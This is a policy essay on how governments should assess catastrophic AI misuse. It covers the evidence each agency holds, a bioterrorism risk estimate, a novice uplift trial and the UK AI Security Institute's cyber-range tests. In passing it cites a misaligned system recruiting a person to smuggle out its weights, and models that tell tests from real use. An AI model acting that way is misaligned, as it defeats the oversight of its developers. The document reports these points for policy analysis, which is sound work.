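# Which government bodies should assess catastrophic AI misuse, and how such bodies are built

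## What has to be assessed, and which agencies hold the evidence

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause mass casualties or damage on a national scale, mainly through biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Governments began to worry about it as general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, became able to answer expert questions in biology and write malicious code. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose models in cyber operations. To decide what to do, a government needs a threat assessment, which is a judgement of who might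 cause a harm, whether they could, and how likely it is.

Misuse calls for different evidence from two other kinds of AI harm, misalignment and mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, groups AI harms partly by which party has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, for instance a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure (the power, water, transport and communication networks on which a country depends). In misalignment the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A mistake involves no adversary. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The resulting blackout might look the same in all three cases, but only the hacker has a motive, a history and contacts, and may already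 be known to somebody in government.

Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also count an act as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes, which is too narrow for a government's purposes. A state that trained its own model to design pathogens would be at least as dangerous as a terrorist using a chatbot, and catastrophic misuse covers both. The term excludes fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, which are well-documented malicious uses of AI, because the harm is smaller in scale.

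### Assessment and the tasks around it

An assessment produces a judgement that someone else may act on. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a decision maker who must choose whether to allow the release of an AI system that might enable ordinary software developers to attack critical infrastructure. Assessors start from that decision and use it to build a threat model, which describes who would attack, how and with what. From this they identify which capabilities the attacker would need from the system, and finally they set the threshold at which such a capability counts as dangerous.

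Regulators have a different job, which is to set duties for AI developers and penalise those that breach them. Investigators gather evidence about particular suspects, under legal rules on searches and interception and often for use at trial. Once an attack has begun, health authorities, emergency services and network defenders have to limit the damage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) separates detection from response in its analysis of possible AI emergencies in the United States, and urges the government to make clear which agency is responsible for what. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) also finds that responsibility for specific risk areas is unclear, and proposes a central coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to act.

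Skill in one of these tasks does not carry over to another. A detective who knows a suspect well may be unable to tell whether a new model makes that suspect more dangerous. People treat the tasks as one because each produces something the others can use. A regulator may be able to compel a developer to hand over test results, and an investigator learns how real plotters behave. But combining the tasks can reduce the information government receives. O'Brien and colleagues found that people already have several disincentives to report capabilities to government, and a developer has more to fear from an assessor who can also fine it.

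For cyber attacks, the assessor must examine the real-world feasibility and cost of misuse, the motives and abilities of the likely attackers, and concrete scenarios, according to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Assessing any kind of catastrophic misuse draws on four kinds of evidence: what models can do, who intends harm, what an attack physically requires, and what developers see in their own usage records. No single type of government body normally holds all four.

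### What models can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods. In an automated assessment, evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results. This test is easy to repeat but does not closely reproduce the trial and error of a real attempt. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model, for example to see whether it can plan a new experiment or tell a promising idea from a bad one. A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with a control group who do not. It measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than with the means they already had. In practice, participants perform a safe substitute for the harmful task.

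None of these methods is conclusive on its own. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Evaluators have so far done little to specify the attacker they have in mind, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*. This matters because a result obtained with biology students provides little evidence about a state weapons programme.

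Developers get this evidence first because they have the models. In government, it is usually held by a dedicated institute, a new body created mainly to study and test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Such an institute employs people who understand the models, and it relies on pre-deployment access, which means that a developer lets an outside body test a model before its public release. It rarely has its own intelligence about attackers, and it often can't require developers to give it access. The testing centre in the US Commerce Department, for instance, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026).

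Other agencies face the same obstacle. An unreleased model is a company's property, and companies have commercial reasons to keep what they know about it secret. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without reporting duties, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their weights. Any agency with the necessary computers and skill can test them after release, but by then attackers have them too and nobody can recall them.

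### Who intends harm

Evidence of intent comes mostly from secret agencies and the police, and the law divides the work among them. A security service, such as MI5 in Britain or the FBI in the United States (which is also a police force), investigates threats inside the country. The UK's *Security Service Act 1989* gives MI5 the job of protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism and sabotage. MI5's head must ensure that it obtains only the information its functions require, and discloses information only for those functions, to prevent or detect serious crime, or for criminal proceedings. MI5 could still tell an AI institute that a terrorist group had taken an interest in a certain toxin, but it would need a reason connected to its own work, and an institute's scientific curiosity is unlikely to be one.

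A foreign intelligence agency collects and analyses secret information about other states and groups abroad. The best-known example is the CIA, which has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions, according to the US intelligence community's page *Central Intelligence Agency*. The Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry in the 1970s into the CIA's domestic activities, read the agency's founding statute in a similar way. Its *Legal Analysis* says that all the agency's functions must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. A foreign weapons programme that uses AI therefore clearly falls within the CIA's remit, but an American who plans an attack alone in the United States with an American chatbot ordinarily does not.

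Signals intelligence agencies, such as the NSA in the United States and GCHQ in Britain, intercept communications and usually also advise on cyber defence. They see both what attackers write to each other and how attackers break into networks. Special legal limits usually apply when these agencies intercept communications at home, and they have much less technical expertise in biology or chemistry than in computing.

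Even where the law allows an agency to share evidence, it may be reluctant to do so because a single detail in a report could reveal the informant or intercepted line it came from. Outsiders therefore tend to get conclusions without the evidence behind them. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with sabotage of AI development, proposes a standing exchange in the United States in which agencies would supply profiles of hostile actors, and developers would supply incident reports and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The same exchange would help assess weapons misuse, because testers need to know which actors they are supposed to imitate.

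### What an attack requires

An attacker can fail even with correct instructions from a model. They still have to obtain the materials, make the agent, keep it stable and deliver it, and each step may require equipment or practical skill. Bengio and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to assess how much these material barriers hold people back. The barriers greatly affect any estimate of risk, because help with an easy step changes little while a hard one remains.

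Weapons laboratories employ the people best placed to judge what an attack requires. These are state research establishments that design and maintain weapons or study them for defence. According to Horizon, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, combine secure facilities with deep knowledge of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Such laboratories are not responsible for tracking suspects, and like everyone else they depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

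The agencies that hold this evidence keep much of it secret from other bodies. The case for secrecy is strong here, because an account of where amateurs go wrong would also show them what to fix. As a result, an institute's scientists may establish that a model answers a question correctly without learning whether the question concerns a step where amateurs usually fail.

Cyber attacks, by contrast, need no rare material. Assessing them requires knowing how a particular power station or payment system works, which parts are out of date, and how long repairs would take. Infrastructure operators hold most of this information, and they are often private companies with their own reasons to keep it confidential.

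### What developers see

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can see how people use it, sometimes long before any agency notices them. A Canadian case shows both the value of these records and how they can fail to reach the authorities. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later wrote to a Canadian minister that its automated system had detected an account that broke the company's rules in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but it did not tell the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that roughly a dozen employees had debated the case and some wanted to alert the police. In February 2026 the account's owner shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI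 contacted the police after the attack.

The shooting was not catastrophic misuse as defined above, and nobody has shown that a report would have prevented it, but a warning about a planned biological attack might have to pass through the same sort of company review. OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting, which CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company defended a high threshold by citing privacy and the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, blames Parliament for not setting a clear legal framework for what AI companies must do when they detect dangerous behaviour.

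Korea is in a similar position to Canada. The Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026), in the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, points out that Korean statutes do not require private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime, and that a platform that volunteers a user's conversations to investigators may face a dispute under privacy law. He adds that a company that screens conversations may bear more legal responsibility than one that does not.

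Global News reported that OpenAI has since made its threshold "more flexible". The company claims it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many referrals, if any, concerned weapons capable of mass casualties. A test of imminence also fits a shooting better than a weapons project, in which a person might study for a year without ever seeming about to act. Referrals about individuals also do not show an assessor the pattern across many users, which may matter more. Developers have no usage records for open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

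### Secrecy, and the question of who should assess

Much of the difficulty in joining this evidence comes from classification. A government classifies information by assigning it a level of secrecy based on the harm its release could do, and the level determines who may read it, in which rooms and on which computers. British criminal law also considers harm. Under the UK Parliament's *Official Secrets Act 1989*, whether disclosing some kinds of material is an offence depends partly on whether the disclosure would be likely to cause damage. A security clearance is a government's decision, after checking someone's background, that they may see information up to a certain level. To see a particular file, they must also need the information for their work.

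At a new body, an engineer without clearance can test a model but cannot read the intelligence that would show what to test for, and waiting for clearance can delay a project by months. Sometimes the test itself is secret. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director uses the results in deciding which models to designate as "covered frontier models" for their cyber capability. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test, but it also prevents independent scientists from checking whether the test is sound.

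When secret information is spread across agencies, governments have often set up a fusion centre, which brings together staff and information from several agencies to produce one assessment. Its analysts hold clearances and can compare material that their home agencies would not release more widely. A fusion centre usually collects little or no information itself, so it depends on what its contributors share. Bringing officials together also does not give them access to an unreleased model or a company's usage records.

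Countries have not settled on one arrangement, and some have changed course quickly. In the United States, a 2024 presidential memorandum gave the civilian testing institute formal links with intelligence, defence and energy bodies, MeriTalk reported. President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) identified this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That same month, Horizon described a dispute over the decision to place model evaluation inside an intelligence agency, in which OpenAI was among those who wanted a civilian body to do it. An intelligence agency already has the classified information and cleared staff, while a civilian institute may have to ask both developers and agencies for what it needs. But a civilian institute can publish its methods and recruit scientists who would not work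 in secret.

Any government has to decide which body should assess catastrophic AI misuse and how to build that body's capacity to do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers, competitive pay and reliable funding for an enlarged American centre. An existing agency that took on the work would have to find much the same experts.

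## How a threat assessment is put together: an estimate for a biological attack

The simplest way to turn a test result into a judgement of risk is to multiply three numbers:

expected attacks a year = people with intent × chance that each attempts an attack that year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that 50 people want to carry out a biological attack, that each has a 2% chance of attempting one in a given year, and that 1% of attempts succeed. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) Multiplying these gives an average of 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century.

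Uplift changes the last number, the success rate. If a new AI model raised it from 1% to 3%, the product would be 0.03, or about one attack every 33 years. The assessor needs the success rates both with and without the model, and some tests provide only one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an early exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

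The number of people with intent is much harder to determine. If it is 5 rather than 50, the estimate with AI falls to 0.003 attacks a year, or about one in three centuries. If it is 500, the estimate rises to 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. This range far outweighs a threefold uplift. An institute that had measured uplift perfectly could not tell a minister which rate to expect. An intelligence agency that knew every suspect but had no test results could not either, because it would not know how likely the suspects were to succeed.

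The final step is to multiply the expected number of attacks a year by the expected harm per attack. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people on average, 0.01 attacks a year would mean 10 expected deaths a year, and 0.03 would mean 30. Such averages can mislead anyone planning hospital capacity, since most years would bring no deaths and one year might bring thousands.

### Righetti's estimate

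Righetti (2025) made a much more detailed estimate of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. He considered one type of attack, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release an engineered virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He left out state programmes, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so his result covers only part of the biological risk.

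His calculation starts at the other end from the simple one. It begins with everyone who has the money to try, narrows them down to those who could succeed, and only then asks how many would want to. His central estimates differ greatly between three groups of people:

| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
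| Chance of making the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with advanced AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Chance of overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory | about 65% | about 26% | about 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, with advanced AI help | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Without advanced AI help, these inputs imply that about 89,000 people in the world could carry out such an attack, and that there is roughly a 1% chance each year that one of them does. Righetti assumed that a released virus would have a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. He estimated a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying the central inputs does not give exactly these results because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range. His 90% range for deaths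 is 146 to 35,000 a year.

Righetti then defined an AI scenario by the results of two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates use AI to write attack plans that judges appointed by the US national security community rate as satisfactory. He estimated that if a model passed both tests and nobody added safeguards, the number of capable people would rise to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic to 1.05% and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people would rise elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are much less likely to try.

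Some of these inputs depend on assumptions that a reader could easily reject. Righetti assumed that only about a third of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Under this assumption, an AI system would change the total much only if it helped people who give up early. He also left the chance of overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory unchanged in the AI scenario, assuming that better plans would raise it as much as less able people reaching that stage would lower it.

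Intent is among the least certain inputs. Righetti's estimate for science graduates ranges from 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the same hundredfold spread as in the simple example. He estimated about 0.01 from past cases of terrorists who sought such weapons, and about 0.1 from the record of attempts to assassinate American presidents. The biosecurity experts and forecasters he surveyed gave answers as high as 100, though he suspected that some of them had misread the question.

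Public records may miss most of the people who intend to carry out an attack. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year there really intend to use it, over 30 times the public rate. He concluded that government agencies with private information may be better able than outside researchers to narrow this range.

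Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimate and gave their own. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without advanced AI help and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's figures. The reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers before they gave theirs, so this agreement is weaker support than it appears. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

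### A laboratory trial of uplift

The chance of success is the easiest input to study by experiment, though in biology an experiment can cover only part of an attack. In cybersecurity, a tester can have a model attack a simulated network and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can safely do the equivalent with a dangerous pathogen, and Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) reports that risks are harder to assess in bioscience than in cybersecurity.

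Evaluators often use written tests instead. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about laboratory problems. Novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. An assessor who took these scores at face value would conclude that a novice with a chatbot is now about as capable as an expert.

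Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Righetti was one of the senior authors, so the trial is not fully independent of his risk estimate.

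Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did get further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

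The main result is also very uncertain, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result's 95% interval extends up to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, which would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%. That increase of roughly ten percentage points is about as large as the one in Righetti's AI scenario. So the trial found no sign of a dangerous uplift in mid-2025 models, but it was too small to rule one out with confidence.

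The trial is much weaker evidence about models released in 2026. Participants used models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered between June and August 2025, and how far the result applies to newer ones depends on why the novices failed. An analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, though they might not help much if the novices failed only because they lacked manual skill.

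Users will probably improve too as they grow used to chatbots. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But the trial gave everyone an equipped laboratory and materials, and it split the work into separate tasks. Real attackers would have to obtain the laboratory and materials themselves and put the steps together, so 5.2% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

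Trials of this kind will usually test older models than the ones governments are worried about. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, against 3 months for the median preprint (a paper released before peer review). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports a similar complaint about biology from an expert roundtable in June 2025, where one participant pointed out that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. An agency that has to decide about a new model this month will therefore have scores from written tests of that model and laboratory results for its predecessors, and will have to guess how the two relate.

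### The objection of false precision

Critics of such estimates argue that multiplying several guesses together makes them look like a measurement. An official who reads "2,000 deaths a year" in a briefing may forget that the range ran from 146 to 35,000. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so nobody can check the answer against past events. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models. The inputs also affect one another. Somebody skilled enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably also better than average at avoiding mistakes elsewhere, and somebody who expects to succeed is more likely to try. Righetti adjusted for these links by judgement rather than modelling them formally.

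Peppin and colleagues doubt the evidence used in the calculation. They reviewed the research published before Hong's trial and found it immature and often speculative. The studies that compared chatbots with the internet found no statistically significant uplift, and they tested only early stages of an attack, finding information and making plans. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. But the largest of these studies had 100 participants, and a small study can easily miss a real effect, as the calculations for Hong's trial show.

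The main reply is that governments must decide whether to require safeguards even without an estimate of the risk, and either choice assumes something about how likely an attack is. If the estimate is written down, other experts can see which input they disagree with and how much it affects the result. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to analyse the whole chain of an attack, including access to materials and specialist skills, and Righetti's calculation is an attempt to do that.

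Estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk are also more reliable than estimates of the total risk. In the simple example, AI triples the risk whether 5 people have intent or 500, because that unknown number is the same with and without AI. Righetti's estimate of the risk rises sevenfold in his AI scenario and the reviewers' estimate rises sixfold, although the six experts taken alone raised theirs only threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year. The comparison becomes less reliable if AI also makes people more willing to try. Righetti found that expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only science graduates' laboratory success rate, to about 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempts, to one per million a year. When he raised both together, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

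But a government cannot tell from a ratio alone whether safeguards are worth their cost, since three times a negligible risk may still be negligible. It also needs an estimate of the total risk, and the critics are right that a single figure would be too precise. An assessor can reasonably report a range, say which input accounts for most of the uncertainty, and revise the range when new evidence arrives. The Federation of American Scientists' report advises policymakers to avoid overconfidence in either direction, whether by assuming that a model's impressive answers mean real-world capability or that today's obstacles will last.

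### Which agency supplies each number

Security services and foreign intelligence agencies are the main sources for how many people intend an attack and how likely each is to try. Weapons laboratories can best estimate the chance of success without AI, partly because some of the necessary tests require classified knowledge. A dedicated institute measures how much AI changes that chance, using models that developers provide. Public health agencies can estimate the harm from an epidemic with little classified information, because there is a large public record of natural epidemics.

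These bodies need to consult each other when producing their estimates. In Righetti's scenario, AI makes science graduates eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory but biology PhDs only twice as likely. If a security service is worried about trained biologists, a trial with undergraduates gives the wrong figure for uplift, and the institute will not know this unless somebody tells it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly argues that the real risk depends on whom the tools help most, and notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise. Several participants at the Federation's roundtable suggested publishing general findings and sharing the sensitive details through protected channels.

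The trials that produce experimental evidence also need steady funding. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts its government funding at £100 million, with up to £200 million more committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. That could pay for larger and more frequent trials than Hong's, but up to two-thirds of the money would come from companies whose models they would test.

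## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The government announced an initial £100 million for it in April 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year. He recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* report. In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which he launched at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

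The institute tests advanced AI models before and after release and tells ministers what it finds. It has never had the power to approve or ban a model. It published its first evaluation results in May 2024, about six months after its launch and 13 months after the government announced the taskforce's funding. They covered five models from major developers, which the institute did not name.

### The move to security

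On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The change was smaller than the new name suggests. Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same. Ten days later, he added in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities its staff had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. In mid-2026 AISI still listed research on some subjects that have little to do with misuse: whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, how people could control a misaligned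 system, and how AI might influence people's views.

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which works jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explains the team's method. The team first works out which crimes AI could assist, and at which stages it would help a criminal most. It then measures how much models add to a criminal's abilities, using automated tests and specialists who play the part of criminals. It also searches anonymised, open-source records of AI use for signs of misuse and attempts to get round safeguards. Officials who work on national security and serious crime advise the team throughout.

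The team combines test results with advice about real offenders and some usage data, which gives it more of the evidence that a threat assessment needs than model testing alone would. But the usage data is anonymised, so it cannot lead to a suspect, and the team's announced priorities, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, fall outside catastrophic misuse. The team is therefore more useful as an example of how to bring testers and crime specialists together than as a source of evidence about mass-casualty attacks.

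### Money and staff

AISI's funding has grown well beyond the taskforce's first £100 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that the government granted AISI £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million. In May 2026 The Star put total government backing at £360 million and staff at roughly 100. The following month AISI itself reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star's count may leave out some of those other teams.

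AISI has priority access to a share of more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, so its annual budget understates what the government provides. It also distributes over £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At £66 million a year, that would fund almost two years of work. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists this funding as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security, which also includes the AI Biosecurity Lab. techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for more AISI funding, describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's contributions to the lab as model credits and access, so they may include little or no cash.

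The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Its place in government

AISI spent its first two and a half years inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved that department, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. A government spokeswoman told the House of Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. The move brought the institute closer to the people who take national decisions, but it also caused disruption. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which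 he equated to three generations of advanced AI models.

AISI has three main security partners. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, is Britain's technical authority on cyber security. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the defence ministry's research organisation, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research works on the security of AI. The government also says AISI works with the wider "national security community", but does not name each agency.

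People have also moved between these bodies. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director, replacing its founding director, Oliver Ilott. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Someone with his background knows what those agencies can share and whom to ask for it. By November 2026 the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

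AISI's best-documented exchange is with the NCSC, which advises it on designing realistic cyber tests and turns the results into guidance for British organisations. The Star reports that AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. AISI also exchanges findings with allied governments under agreements such as the one with Australia's institute, announced in May 2026 in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Much less is public about what Dstl contributes or whether AISI's scientists see intelligence about particular groups. Outsiders can therefore confirm that AISI has the right partners, but they can't tell how often secret reports change what it tests.

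### Attack simulations

AISI's cyber tests are the best public evidence of how far its methods have developed. The tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its ability to find security flaws, became the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

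By itself, the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions given ten attempts each would have scores at least that far apart about a quarter of the time. It matters more that a model finished at all, since no earlier model had.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The builders had help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and did not deliberately include a route for the attacker to find.

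The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its only instruction is to obtain a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of those systems.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer model was also cheaper and faster:

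| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a successful run | $429 | $168 |

These results do not mean that either model could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. It also lacked one of the main Windows defences for stored passwords, which did not work well in the simulation. It had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

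AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve performance. That fairly describes what the models can do in a laboratory, but the test used one network with no active defenders, and a defended network might still stop them. AISI also tested the models alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, so the test does not give the uplift figure that a threat assessment needs.

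The institute's experts had planned to use the Zero Energy range for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. Once a model succeeds in every run, testers can distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one only by time and cost. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If each range takes five months to build and lasts for a single generation of models, a testing body will need a permanent team to build them.

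### From results to government action

The NCSC acted on the Zero Energy results as soon as AISI published them on 1 December 2026. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called them a significant step up but cautioned that they did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The NCSC warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It told organisations to disconnect anything that did not need the internet, take old systems offline and rehearse their response to an attack. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the NCSC also wanted organisations to fix known flaws within hours.

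Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but the test results changed how urgent it was. AISI provided the measurements, and the NCSC, an established agency with its own audience, issued the warning. An institute without the NCSC behind it would have had much more trouble reaching the organisations concerned.

AISI has also tried to estimate how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. According to its home page, recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the four-to-seven-month gap holds, attackers could have an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Fakti.bg reports that AISI itself expects comparable open-weight models in 2027.

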